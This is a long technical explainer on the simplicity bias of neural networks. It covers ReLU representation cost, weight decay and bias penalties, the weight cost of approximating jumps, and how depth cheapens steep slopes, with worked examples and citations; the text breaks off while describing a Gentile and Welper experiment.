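# Why neural networks learn smooth functions more readily than sharp, discrete ones

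## What smooth and sharp mean for a neural network

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes little by little until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Usually many different functions match the examples equally well, and the one that training reaches determines how the network behaves on new inputs. Researchers have found fairly regularly that networks trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure, tend to fit data with functions that vary gently. They learn jumps, thresholds and bit-by-bit rules later, with more difficulty, or not at all. The usual explanation is that training favours small weights, while a sharp step needs large ones. The claim about sharp steps is simple arithmetic, but the claim about training is a generalisation and is much less secure.

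### The network and its training

The smallest network that shows the effect has one input, one layer of m neurons and one output:

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + … + aₘ·ReLU(wₘx + bₘ) + c

ReLU (rectified linear unit) returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. The w's are input weights, the a's are output weights, and the b's and c are offsets called biases. Each neuron is flat on one side of the point x = −b/w and a sloped straight line on the other, so it gives f one kink, where the slope changes by |a·w|. Two neurons are enough to make a ramp. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) is 0 until x = 0, climbs to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. The ramp width is the length of the input interval over which a function climbs from one level to the next, here 1. No network of this form can produce a true jump, which has width zero, because every term in the sum is continuous.

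Training reduces a measure of error called the loss, often the average squared difference between the outputs and their targets. Gradient descent computes how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. For example, a single neuron a·ReLU(wx) with a = w = 0.5 outputs 0.25 when x = 1. If the target is 1 and this is the only training example, the loss is 0.5625. The derivative of the loss with respect to each weight is −0.75, so with a learning rate (the multiplier on each step) of 0.1, both weights rise to 0.575 and the loss falls to about 0.45.

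Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, λ/2 times the sum of squared weights, so every step also shrinks each weight by a fixed proportion, the learning rate times λ. With both set to 0.1, the shrinkage is 1% per step. The two weights above would reach 0.57 instead of 0.575, and a weight that received no gradient from the examples would drop from 0.5 to about 0.18 in a hundred steps. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes λ = 0.1 as a kind of default for training large language models.

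Initialisation is the choice of starting weights, normally random numbers around zero, and their scale strongly affects how the network learns. In *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) write the typical size of a starting weight as 1/m^γ, where m is the size of the layer. The schemes built into common software correspond to γ = 1/2, which gives 0.1 for m = 100. In one experiment with 100 neurons, they used γ = 2, which gives 0.0001. When weights start that small, they have to grow and change direction a lot before the network fits anything, and along the way the neurons gather into groups that share a direction, which is called condensation. When weights start large, the network is in the lazy regime, where each weight barely moves and the network behaves like a fixed kernel method, a classical technique that predicts by weighted comparison with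 the training examples.

### The argument in steps

With these pieces the usual explanation runs as follows.

1. Training favours small weights and few distinct neurons. Weight decay shrinks weights directly, and a small start leaves them small unless the data pull them up. Gradient descent may also prefer some solutions over others without any penalty term, which researchers call implicit regularisation. Neurons that share a direction count as one: 3·ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x) is simply 7·ReLU(x).
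2. Small weights keep the slope small. The slope of f at any point is the sum of a·w over the neurons that are active there. It cannot exceed the sum of all the |a·w|, and that sum cannot exceed half the sum of squared weights, because |a·w| is never more than (a² + w²)/2.
3. A step needs a steep slope. To climb by 1 within a ramp width of 0.01, a function must have a slope of at least 100 somewhere.
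4. So a step is expensive in weights, and training that favours small weights will put it off or smooth it over unless the data force it.

In their textbook *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) already recommended weight decay as a way to build in a preference for smooth functions, because large weights "tend to cause sharp transitions". Their networks used sigmoid neurons, whose S-shaped response steepens as the input weight grows. In one example, they trained a network with 50 and 10 neurons in its two hidden layers on 31 points for 200 epochs (passes through the data), then turned on weight decay and continued to 5,000 epochs. The network had far more freedom than the data could constrain, but its final response was smooth and looked essentially like that of a single sigmoid neuron. They also warned that the right amount of decay is hard to predict, and they thought one of their own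 smoothed surfaces still looked somewhat overfitted.

Steps 2 and 3 are arithmetic, so only step 1 is in doubt. There is good evidence for it in small networks. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 ReLU neurons on four points, with large initial weights and weight decay. The loss reached its minimum at epoch 447, when the neurons still pointed in all directions. By epoch 80,000 the neurons had formed tight groups, and the function had come close to the target, which has only two kinks. So weight decay can cause condensation even without small initial weights, though here it took more than a hundred times as long as fitting the data. It is less clear whether the same pressure matters in the largest models. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) points out that modern training sets have far more data points than the network has weights,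 which makes overfitting unlikely, and it treats weight decay mainly as a way to control the course of training.

The first step also conflates a preference for few distinct neurons, which limits the number of kinks, with a preference for small weights, which keeps slopes gentle. These preferences can favor different functions. A network with one distinct neuron has a single kink, but the line beyond it can be steep if the weights are large. A network with many distinct neurons can spread the same change of slope over many small kinks and look much rounder.

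Step 2 works in only one direction. Small weights guarantee a gentle function, but large weights can also produce one, because their contributions can cancel or never act together. In deep networks, the function can be far gentler than the size of the weights would allow. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) studied Lipschitz bounds, which are upper limits on how much an output can change per unit of change in the input. For a network of several ReLU layers, one such bound is the product of the norms (sizes) of its weight matrices. They also trained transformers, the architecture behind language models. A transformer held to a bound below 10 predicted internet text with 21.2% accuracy, against 39.4% for an ordinary one. To match the ordinary one, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264. Yet on a batch of 393,000 tokens (pieces of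 text), the largest value inside that network was 160, while the ordinary network reached 148,480. The network stayed far from the worst case its bound allowed, so a large product of weight norms is weak evidence of a steep function.

### Three things called sharp

In the argument above, a function is "sharp" if its output jumps, or nearly jumps, as a continuous input changes. For example, a rule that gives 0 for every x below 0.5 and 1 for every x above it is sharp. Slope is the natural measure of this sharpness, and the argument applies directly to such functions.

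A function on strings of bits has no slope in the ordinary sense, because there are no inputs between 0 and 1. Such a function is called sharp if its output flips when a single bit flips. Parity, which reports whether the number of ones is odd or even, is the extreme case because every flip changes the answer. The argument from steep slopes does not carry over unchanged, because neighbouring inputs are a full unit apart. A network can get from 0 to 1 between them with a slope of 1, which is no steeper than the ramp above. If such functions are hard to learn, there must be another reason, such as how many times the output must change direction or how little can be learned about the output from any one bit alone.

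"Sharp" can also describe a learning curve. A network's accuracy on unseen data sometimes rises suddenly long after it has fitted the training data, an effect known as grokking. The sudden change is in the timing of learning, and the final function can still be very smooth. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, the error on unseen data fell late in this way as the network moved towards a simpler function. The target was a flat stretch between two lines with slopes of magnitude 0.2.

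### Measures of simplicity

Researchers often describe the general pattern as a simplicity bias, a tendency of networks to fit data with simple functions. The phrase means little until someone fixes the measure. Five are in common use:

- Total change of slope: the sum of the absolute changes of slope over all kinks or, for a curved function, the integral of |f″|. The ramp of width 1 scores 2.
- Number of kinks: how many times a piecewise-linear function changes slope. The same ramp again scores 2.
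- Frequency: how quickly the waves oscillate that add up to the function. *SimBa* (2024) takes the average frequency, weighting each by the size of its wave.
- Sensitivity: for a function of bits, the average number of single-bit flips that change the output. On three bits, parity scores 3, the majority vote 1.5 and "copy the first bit" 1.
- Description length: the length of the shortest description of the function. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add the cost of describing the data once the rule is known, so that a more complex rule has to pay for itself by predicting better.

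These measures can give very different results. Narrowing the ramp from a width of 1 to a width of 0.001 leaves the number of kinks at 2 and hardly lengthens the description, but it multiplies the total change of slope by a thousand. Holmes (2023), in *Points of non-linearity of functions generated by random neural networks*, gives the example of a triangular sawtooth, which has a short formula but two kinks in every unit of length, and is relatively hard for ReLU networks to learn. Holmes concludes that geometric measures may capture the bias of networks better than description length does, at least in some settings. The paper's calculations use networks with random weights and no training data, so they support that conclusion only indirectly.

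*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews earlier work on functions of bits, in which different complexity measures, including sensitivity, correlated well with one another. Parity is an exception, because it can be described in a single sentence but has the highest possible sensitivity.

The size of the weights is a poor measure of simplicity in larger networks. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier under 27 different settings and compared several measures with the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on unseen data. Larger weights tended to go with smaller gaps, the opposite of what we would expect if small weights meant simple functions and simple functions generalised well. A better measure came from fitting polynomials to the network's output along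 lines between data points. The gap tended to be larger when the high-degree terms contributed more.

### What a network can represent and what training finds

The universal approximation theorem says that a network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can match any continuous function as closely as one likes on a bounded range of inputs. *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of Neural Networks and Deep Learning, shows why by building functions out of steps. A sigmoid neuron with an input weight of 2 or 3 gives a broad curve. Above 100 the curve begins to look like a step, and at 999 it is a step for most purposes. Pairs of these neurons make bumps of any height, and enough bumps can approximate any continuous curve. The construction sets all its input weights to about 1,000, whereas weight decay and small initial weights work against such large values,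 which helps explain why networks can have trouble learning functions they are able to represent.

The theorem doesn't cover discontinuous functions, but a network can approximate a jump everywhere except in a narrow window around it. Larger weights can make this window as narrow as one likes, according to Engineering LibreTexts' *Fixing up the step functions*, which reprints the end of the chapter. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) note in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that a large enough network can compute any function of bits exactly, although the naive construction grows exponentially with the number of bits.

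All of this concerns what a network could compute with some setting of its weights. Gradient descent may still fail to find that setting. ReLU networks whose width grows only in proportion to the number of bits can represent every parity function, but *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that gradient descent cannot learn the whole class of functions such networks represent in any polynomial number of steps. The proof covers gradient descent on the full data, not the stochastic versions that use random samples, and it guarantees only that some hard target exists, so most targets may still be easy. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach and Yehudai, 2021) bears more directly on the preference for simple functions. It proves that gradient descent can train a deep network to learn a function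 only if a shallow network can approximate that function at least weakly. For transformers, *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) argues that theories of what the architecture can express do not account for what it learns in practice.

Universal approximation is too general to explain a preference. Polynomials have the same guarantee, as the essay *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap* points out, and the theorem doesn't specify the resources a good fit requires. Classical results mostly measure those resources by counting neurons. In *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019) allowed unlimited neurons and asked how small the weights could be. A function's representation cost is the smallest possible value of half the sum of squared weights, excluding biases, needed to represent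 it. They derived this cost exactly for functions of a single variable.

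## Joining points on a line with the smallest weights

For a function f of one variable, the representation cost that Savarese and colleagues derived is

R(f) = max( ∫|f″(x)| dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| )

The integral is the total change of slope. The other term adds the slope at the far left to the slope at the far right. The formula assumes one hidden layer, as many neurons as needed, and no penalty on the biases.

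The formula therefore gives 2 for the ramp of width 1, since its end slopes are both zero. It also gives 2 for the straight line f(x) = x, which has no kinks but has end slopes that add up to 2. A network with no separate linear term has to build this line from two neurons, as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). The end slopes rarely determine the result, because the integral is at least as large as the end-slope term if f is level anywhere.

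### Where the formula comes from

Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c, multiplying a neuron's input weight w and bias by c and dividing its output weight a by c changes the penalty but not the function. For example, a neuron with w = 1 and a = 4 contributes (1 + 16)/2 = 8.5 to half the sum of squares, but only 4 when rescaled to w = a = 2. The lowest possible contribution is |a·w|, which occurs when both weights have the same absolute value. So when every neuron is scaled to minimize the penalty, half the sum of squares equals Σ|aᵢ·wᵢ|.

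Each |aᵢ·wᵢ| is also the size of neuron i's kink. Kinks at the same place can cancel, but they still add to Σ|aᵢ·wᵢ|, so this sum is at least the total change of slope. Every neuron is active at exactly one end of the line, so the two end slopes add up to Σaᵢ·wᵢ. The sum Σ|aᵢ·wᵢ| is therefore also at least |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|. Savarese and colleagues prove that some choice of neurons always attains the larger of these two lower bounds, if necessary in the limit of infinitely many neurons.

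The result still applies to ordinary networks. With N data points, N + 1 neurons are enough to reach the minimum, so adding more does not lower it.

### Many curves at the same price

Savarese and colleagues then asked which function fits a set of points with the smallest weights. Joining the points with straight lines is one answer. Any smooth curve through the points has, somewhere between each neighbouring pair, the same slope as the chord joining that pair. Its slope therefore passes through all the chord slopes in order, so the total change in its slope is at least the sum of the differences between successive chord slopes. Straight lines achieve exactly that sum.

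Straight lines between the points are usually not the only solution. For the points (0,0), (1,0), (2,1) and (3,3), these lines have slopes 0, 1 and 2. They form the function ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2), which has kinks of size 1 at x = 1 and x = 2, so its slope changes by 2 in total. The function 2·ReLU(x − 1.5) passes through the same points with a single kink of size 2, which gives the same total. A curve that follows the parabola (x − 1)² from x = 1 to x = 2 and runs straight on either side also fits the points. It has no kinks, and its slope also changes by 2 in total.

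These fits give different values at x = 1.5 (0.5, 0 and 0.25), but they have the same weight penalty. The penalty is 2 whenever the slope rises from 0 to 2 without ever falling. A fit that stayed at 0 until x = 1.9 and then climbed to 1 at x = 2 would have a penalty of 18, because its slope would rise to 10 and fall back to 2. The penalty grows without limit as the climb narrows towards a jump.

Hanin (2021) described all the minimum-penalty fits for networks with an added, unpenalised linear term ax + b in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*. At each interior data point, the chain of chords bends up, bends down or runs straight on. The fit has to follow the chord between two neighbours that bend in opposite directions, or next to a point with no bend. Along a run of points that all bend upwards, the fit can be any convex curve through them that stays below the chords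 and above the extensions of the chords on either side. The same rule applies, mirrored, to runs that bend downwards. In the example, the points at x = 1 and x = 2 both bend upwards, so the fit between them can be any such convex curve.

Hanin's description implies that no smallest-weight fit is steeper than the steepest straight line between neighbouring data points. If the data come from a function with slopes of at most L, sampled at m evenly spaced points between 0 and 1, every smallest-weight fit stays within 2L/m of that function. This is the strongest argument for the claim that small weights produce smooth functions, although it limits only the slopes and allows corners of any shape.

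Training can also produce different curves with the same minimum cost. Savarese and colleagues fitted ten points, for which the lowest possible cost is 4.35, with networks of 20 and 100 neurons and a weight-decay strength λ of 0.00001. Both networks reached that minimum, but with different curves. Where the curves differed, a gradual change in slope had the same cost as an abrupt one. Networks with two, three and four hidden layers, trained on the same points, also produced functions that minimise the one-layer cost. Savarese and colleagues call this result anecdotal, and it comes from only one data set.

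### Does training reach the minimum?

The theorems describe fits with the smallest weights, but training may not reach one. Hanin considered it plausible, but by no means obvious, that gradient descent with vanishingly small weight decay ends at such a fit, and left the question open.

Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, answered part of it for classification, where each point has a label of +1 or −1 and the output only has to be at least 1 on the positive points and at most −1 on the negative ones. They found that including the free linear term makes every place where the weights could come to rest a global minimum, whereas training without it can get stuck. For the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 with alternating labels, the minimum size of the weights is 6, but a network of four neurons without the term can also come to rest at 7 or 11.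 The term does not change which functions need the smallest weights, at least when the labels switch three times or more and zero lies suitably among the data.

They then trained networks on random data sets, using 60 random seeds for each setting. With the linear term, training reached the minimum or came close to it. Without it, the best runs reached the minimum, but the average run typically stayed well above it. The theory's basic network has no linear term, so training it at most tends toward the minimum, even in one dimension.

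### Penalising the biases

So far the biases have been free. That matches common practice, since weight decay usually leaves biases out, and many people assume that it makes little difference. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, showed that in theory it makes a large one. If the penalty includes b², the cheapest scaling of a neuron costs |a|·√(w² + b²) instead of |a·w|. The neuron's kink lies at x = −b/w, so this is the size of the kink times √(1 + x²). With a free linear term, the cost of a whole function becomes

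R(f) = ∫ √(1 + x²)·|f″(x)| dx

The penalty for a kink at zero is unchanged, but at x = 10 it is about ten times as large. In the example, the penalty is now √2 + √5 = 3.650 for the two-kink fit and 2·√3.25 = 3.606 for the one-kink fit. This breaks the tie in favour of fewer neurons.

| Fit between x = 1 and x = 2 | Kinks | Output at x = 1.5 | Cost, biases free | Cost, biases penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
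| Straight chord | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.650 |
| Parabola | none, slope changes continuously | 0.25 | 2 | 3.620 |
| Single corner at 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3.606 |

The reason is the triangle inequality. We can picture a kink of size s at position x as an arrow with coordinates (s, s·x), whose length is the kink's weight penalty. The two kinks of size 1 are the arrows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Laid end to end, they reach (2, 3), which is the arrow for a single kink of size 2 at 1.5. The single arrow is always shorter than the two-arrow path, so merging two kinks of the same sign reduces the penalty whenever the merged function still fits the data.

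Using one kink instead of two reduces the total size of the weights by only about 1% here, and the reduction depends on where zero is. If we shift the four points left to centre them on zero, the total is 2.236 with two kinks and 2 with one. If we shift them a hundred units to the right, both totals are about 203 and differ by less than a millionth. So the pressure towards few neurons can be negligible for data far from zero, even though the theorem still holds exactly.

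### When the cheapest fit has the fewest kinks

Boursier and Flammarion proved that, with penalised biases and an unpenalised linear term, exactly one fit has the smallest penalty. This fit also has the fewest possible kinks if the chain of straight lines joining the data points never bends the same way at more than three points in a row. On a toy data set that meets this condition, the fit they computed had the minimum of 4 kinks, compared with 7 when the points are joined with straight lines.

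The condition is so restrictive that six points sampled from a parabola violate it, because they all bend the same way. Boursier and Flammarion give a six-point counterexample in which the fit with the smallest weights does not have the fewest kinks. When they generated random data with long convex stretches of, say, 35 points, the smallest-weight fit rarely had the fewest kinks. It seemed that it could have close to 34, when 17 would have been enough.

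Classification needs no such condition. Boursier and Flammarion showed that the classifiers with the smallest weights always have the fewest kinks if the size of the weights includes the biases but not the linear term. Drabik and colleagues proved that the classifier with the smallest weights is also unique, with or without the linear term, under the mild assumption on the data mentioned above. If the labels switch r times along the line, it has r − 1 kinks, one in each stretch between two consecutive switches. If the biases aren't counted, there are in general infinitely many classifiers with the smallest weights. Even then, a small amount of weight decay on the usual classification loss narrows the choice by forcing all the kinks in such a stretch to lie between the same two neighbouring inputs.

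For regression, a different penalty removes the condition. Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, replaced Σ|aᵢ·wᵢ| with Σ|aᵢ·wᵢ|^p, with p between 0 and 1. When p = 1/2, the two-kink fit in the example still has a penalty of 2, but the one-kink fit has a penalty of √2, about 1.41. They prove that, for any data set, a small enough p yields a fit with the fewest kinks if the biases and a linear term are free. For several inputs, they prove a similar result about the number of nonzero input weights and biases. These results again concern the global minimum, which gradient descent may not find because the new objective is highly nonconvex.

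Depth might have a similar effect. Savarese and colleagues show that for many deep networks side by side, each with L layers of weights, ordinary weight decay acts like such a penalty with p = 2/L. They did not show this for fully connected deep networks, the usual kind.

Boursier and Flammarion also trained networks of 200 neurons, with λ = 0.001. When the penalty included the biases, the final function had 2 kinks, the smallest number that could fit the data. When it left them out, the neurons' kinks were scattered, and the function was almost smooth around x = −0.5, where the other network had a clear corner. But from a small initialisation, both versions ended with few kinks. Boursier and Flammarion attribute this to implicit regularisation, since gradient descent updates biases in the same way as weights and so can keep them small without an explicit penalty. If they are right, the theory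 with penalised biases may describe ordinary training better than the theory without them, even though the penalty people use in practice leaves biases out.

### Fewer neurons is not the same as smoother

In the four-point example, the fit with the fewest neurons bends most abruptly. Its slope goes from 0 to 2 at a single point, while the straight-line fit makes the same change in two steps and the parabola makes it gradually. The parabola is the smoothest of the three by ordinary standards, but a ReLU network needs infinitely many neurons to produce it exactly. All three have the same steepest slope and the same total change of slope, so a penalty on the weights alone is the same for each. Including the biases makes the penalties differ, and in this case the fit with the sharpest corner has the lowest.

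Counting neurons alone would be even worse, because fits with the same number of neurons can have very different slopes. The three points (0,0), (1,0) and (2,1) need only one neuron, and its kink can lie anywhere from x = 1 up to, but not including, x = 2. Moving the kink from 1 to 1.99 raises the slope from 1 to 100. Nakhleh and Nowak show that their penalty avoids this problem in one dimension, since every fit that minimises the penalty also minimises Σ|aᵢ·wᵢ|.

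It is also unclear whether fewer kinks help a network predict new data. Boursier and Flammarion believe they do, but note that existing guarantees often depend on the size of the weights, not the number of neurons.

### Several inputs

With d inputs, a neuron computes a·ReLU(w·x + b), where w is a list of d weights and w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs. Its kink becomes a crease, which for two inputs is a straight line across the whole plane. The rescaling argument still works, so each neuron contributes |a| times the length of w to the total being minimized, but describing what this means for the function is much harder.

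*A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula for the smallest weight size needed to represent a function f of d inputs, when biases and a linear term are free. It uses the Radon transform, which also underlies the reconstruction of CT scans. For two inputs, the transform adds up the values of f along every straight line. The formula then differentiates these totals d + 1 times as the line shifts sideways, and integrates the absolute value over all lines. The result equals the smallest weight size, up to a constant, when d is odd and f is smooth and fades out at a distance. A more general definition covers the remaining cases. For d = 1 the formula reduces to ∫|f″|.

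Some of the one-dimensional result still holds with more inputs. Making a function a tenth as wide at the same height multiplies its weight penalty by ten. For example, with three inputs, the bump (1 − r²)², where r is the distance from the centre and the function is zero beyond r = 1, has a penalty of about 46. A version a tenth as wide has a penalty of about 463.

But the number of derivatives in the cost grows with the number of inputs, so a function must be smoother to have a finite cost. With five inputs, the same bump has infinite cost because it does not flatten out smoothly enough at its edge. A function can have infinite cost even if its slopes are moderate. With one input, the tent max(0, 1 − |x|) has a cost of 4, but with two inputs, the pyramid max(0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|) has infinite cost, although it is never steeper than √2. No network with a single hidden layer and bounded weights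 can approximate the pyramid arbitrarily well, however many neurons it has.

A second hidden layer solves the problem. Four neurons in the first layer compute |x₁| and |x₂|, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and one in the second applies ReLU to 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|. So whether a function counts as simple depends on the network's depth as well as its weights. Ongie and colleagues conjectured that a continuous piecewise-linear function has finite cost only if some finite network with one hidden layer represents it exactly, which would mean that infinite width never helps with such functions. *Piecewise Linear Functions Representable with Infinite Width Shallow ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) proves the conjecture.

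Ongie and colleagues also proved that no kernel method can have this cost as its norm. The results here therefore do not apply to the lazy regime, where one-dimensional fits are closer to cubic splines.

Hanin completely described the fits with the smallest weights for one input, but no comparable description exists for several inputs. Parhi and Nowak (2020) proved a weaker result in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*. They showed that among all functions that fit N points, at least one with the smallest weights is a network with a linear term and at most N − (d + 1) neurons, where d is the number of inputs. For four points on a line, the limit is two neurons, as in the straight-line fit.

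Parhi and Nowak (2021), in *What Kinds of Functions do Deep Neural Networks Learn?*, extended the result to deep networks by treating each layer as a function of the one before and adding up a penalty on each layer. Under this total penalty, the best fits include deep ReLU networks with linear shortcuts between layers. The penalty is related but not identical to weight decay, so their theorem does not show that ordinary weight decay produces these fits in deep networks.

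## The price of a single jump

A ReLU network can only approach a jump with a steep ramp. With a width of h instead of 1, the two-neuron ramp is:

f(x) = (1/h)·ReLU(x) − (1/h)·ReLU(x − h)

The slope rises from 0 to 1/h at the first kink and returns to 0 at the second, so the total change of slope, and therefore the representation cost, is 2/h. That is 20 at width 0.1, 200 at width 0.01 and 2,000 at width 0.001. A true jump would have infinite representation cost. With one hidden layer, 2/h is the minimum, because any function that is level on both sides and climbs by 1 within a width h must reach a slope of at least 1/h and then return to 0.

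Half of the price comes from levelling off. A function that reaches the slope 1/h and keeps rising at that slope needs only one neuron, and its price is 1/h. The price is also proportional to the height of the step, so two steps of height 0.5 have the same total price as one step of height 1 if all three have the same width.

### Large weights or many neurons

When the ramp's four weights are scaled to minimise half the sum of their squares, each equals √(1/h), which is 10 for a width of 0.01. If we replace each neuron with k identical copies, each copy contributes a kink of only 1/(kh), so its weights shrink to √(1/(kh)). With k = 100, the ramp takes 200 neurons and every weight equals 1. But half the sum of squares is still 200, because there are a hundred times as many weights and each square is a hundred times smaller.

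If no weight may exceed B, one neuron can change the slope by at most B², so the ramp needs at least 2/(hB²) neurons. For B = 0.1 and a width of 0.01, that is 20,000. A step therefore requires either large weights or many neurons, so a wide network can represent one without any unusually large weights.

### The width that weight decay chooses

Suppose that the inputs cover the range from −1 to 1 evenly and that the target jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. A ramp centred on the jump runs from −h/2 to h/2. Its error is zero at both ends of the ramp and grows to 1/2 at the jump, so the squared error over all inputs adds up to

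2·∫₀^(h/2) (1/2 − x/h)² dx = h/12

Savarese and colleagues showed that finding the best weights under weight decay amounts to finding the function with the lowest sum of error and λ times representation cost. For the ramp this sum is h/12 + 2λ/h. A narrower ramp lowers the first term and raises the second. They balance where 1/12 = 2λ/h², which gives

h = √(24λ)

The width is about 0.05 at λ = 0.0001 and 0.49 at λ = 0.01, where the ramp covers a quarter of all inputs. Halving the width requires cutting the weight decay to a quarter of its value. If the loss is the average squared error over this range instead of the total, the error term is half as large and the ramp is about 40% wider.

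The calculation assumes the function is level on either side of the ramp. The optimal function slopes slightly there, because a slope that is the same on both sides adds nothing to the total change of slope. The smaller λ is, the less this matters.

A second obstacle exists even without weight decay. In terms of the slope S = 1/h, the error is 1/(12S), so a small increase in slope lowers it at a rate of 1/(12S²). At a slope of 100, this rate is a hundredth of what it is at a slope of 10. A steeper ramp has fewer inputs on it, so steepening it further reduces the loss by less. We should therefore expect plain gradient descent to sharpen a step more and more slowly.

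### What finite data demand

Fitting a finite data set never requires a true jump, because there is always a gap between the last input labelled 0 and the first labelled 1, and a ramp as wide as that gap fits every point. With n evenly spaced points from −1 to 1, the gap is 2/(n − 1), so the ramp's slope is (n − 1)/2. The slope rises from 0 to this value and then returns to 0, for a total change of n − 1, which is 9 for ten points and 999 for a thousand.

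When the data come from a step, it is also true that only one function fits them with the smallest weights. The chain of chords joining the data points bends upwards at the last point with value 0 and downwards at the first point with value 1, and by Hanin's description the fit must then follow the straight chord between those two points. Weight decay alters this fit only if the data are dense. At λ = 0.0001, the preferred ramp width is about 0.05. Ten points are 0.22 apart, so the penalty hardly matters, but with a thousand points, about 24 lie on the ramp and get values between 0 and 1.

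The data also don't determine where in the gap the jump lies. Morrow, Penwarden and colleagues (2025), in *SUPN*, trained small networks on a function with five jumps, using 2,000 training points, and tested them on a finer grid. In one run, a network fitted the training points around a jump from 0 to 4 perfectly, but climbed at the wrong place between two of them. Its largest error was 4, the full height of the jump. Even ideal placement could not have brought this below 2, because a continuous function has to pass through the midpoint value, 2, which the target skips. Researchers therefore usually measure the fit to a discontinuous target by its average squared error, to which errors in such a narrow strip add little.

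### Depth makes steepness cheaper

With one hidden layer, each path from input to output has two weights. In a deeper network the slope along a path is a product of more factors, and a product of many moderate numbers can be large. Suppose that a chain of L weights must have the product S. Half the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal to S^(1/L), and then it is

(L/2)·S^(2/L)

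No ReLU network with L layers of weights can reach the slope S anywhere with a smaller weight penalty than this, because the slope cannot exceed the product of the layers' norms. With three or more layers, a single chain can also make the whole ramp, as in 1 − ReLU(1 − S·ReLU(x)), which has one neuron in each of two hidden layers. The inner ReLU keeps the function flat up to 0, and the outer one levels it off at x = 1/S. A network with one hidden layer gets only one kink from each neuron, so it needs two neurons and has twice the chain's weight penalty.

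Repeating the weight-decay calculation with this cost gives a preferred width of (12λ)^(L/(L+2)) for L of at least 3.

| Layers of weights | Chain with product 100 | Ramp of width 0.01 | Preferred width, λ = 0.0001 | Preferred width, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 0.049 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 0.011 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 0.004 | 0.17 |

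Depth also increases the weight penalty for gentle slopes. A slope of 1 has a penalty of L/2, which is 1 with two layers and 5 with ten. Raising the slope from 1 to 100 multiplies the penalty by 100 in the two-layer network, but only by about 2.5 in the ten-layer one. If the depth can be chosen freely, the best L for a slope S is about 2·ln S, and the penalty is about e·ln S. A slope of one million then has a penalty of about 38, compared with one million for a chain of two weights.

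This considerably weakens the usual explanation for deep networks. Weight decay still penalizes steepness, but the penalty rises so slowly that a modest gain in accuracy can outweigh it. With two layers of weights, splitting a step among copies added no penalty, but with four, splitting it between two separate chains raises the penalty from 20 to 28, so weight decay favours concentrating the step in one place.

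These are the lowest possible values, and training may not reach them. For instance, if one neuron in a chain of single neurons outputs zero on all the data, no gradient gets past it.

### Counting weights instead of measuring them

Most of approximation theory counts a network's weights and ignores their size, and by that count approximating a jump takes few weights. Petersen and Voigtlaender (2017), in *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks*, constructed ReLU networks that approximate any function of d inputs that is smooth except for jumps across smooth boundaries. To approximate such a function to within an error ε, the networks use a number of nonzero weights proportional to ε^(−2(d−1)/β), where β measures how smooth the pieces and their boundaries are. With two inputs and β = 2, halving the error takes about twice as many weights. The number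 of layers depends on d and β but not on ε.

They also proved that this growth rate is the best possible if each weight must fit in a number of bits proportional to log(1/ε). Their construction includes a small network that sets a function to zero outside a box, and its size stays fixed however accurate it has to be.

A step in one dimension takes few neurons but large weights to approximate. Two neurons can approximate it to any accuracy in squared error by replacing the jump with a steep ramp. But to bring the root of the total squared error down to 0.01, the ramp must be 0.0012 wide, which raises the measure based on weight size to about 1,700 for a network with one hidden layer. Petersen and Voigtlaender's theorem shows that deep networks can represent jumps efficiently, but because they chose the weights by hand, it doesn't show whether training finds such networks.

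### A Gaussian, a cusp and a step

*Approximation results for Gradient Descent trained Shallow Neural Networks in 1d* (Gentile and Welper, 2022) measures how far training falls short. Networks with one hidden layer were trained to fit three functions on the interval from −1 to 1: a smooth Gaussian bump, the cusp 1 − √|x|, and a step from 0 to 1. The cusp is an intermediate case because its slope is unbounded at the tip, which makes its representation cost infinite like the step's, but it steepens gradually. Its slope is 5 at a distance of 0.01 from the tip, whereas a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.01 has a slope of 100.

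The networks had between 18 and 1,000 neurons. All input weights were fixed at 1, and the biases, which set where the kinks are, were trainable. The output weights started at +1 or −1, and Gentile and Welper kept them fixed in one version and trained them in another. The loss was the squared error without a penalty on the weights. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients, and repeated every experiment 100 times from different random starts.

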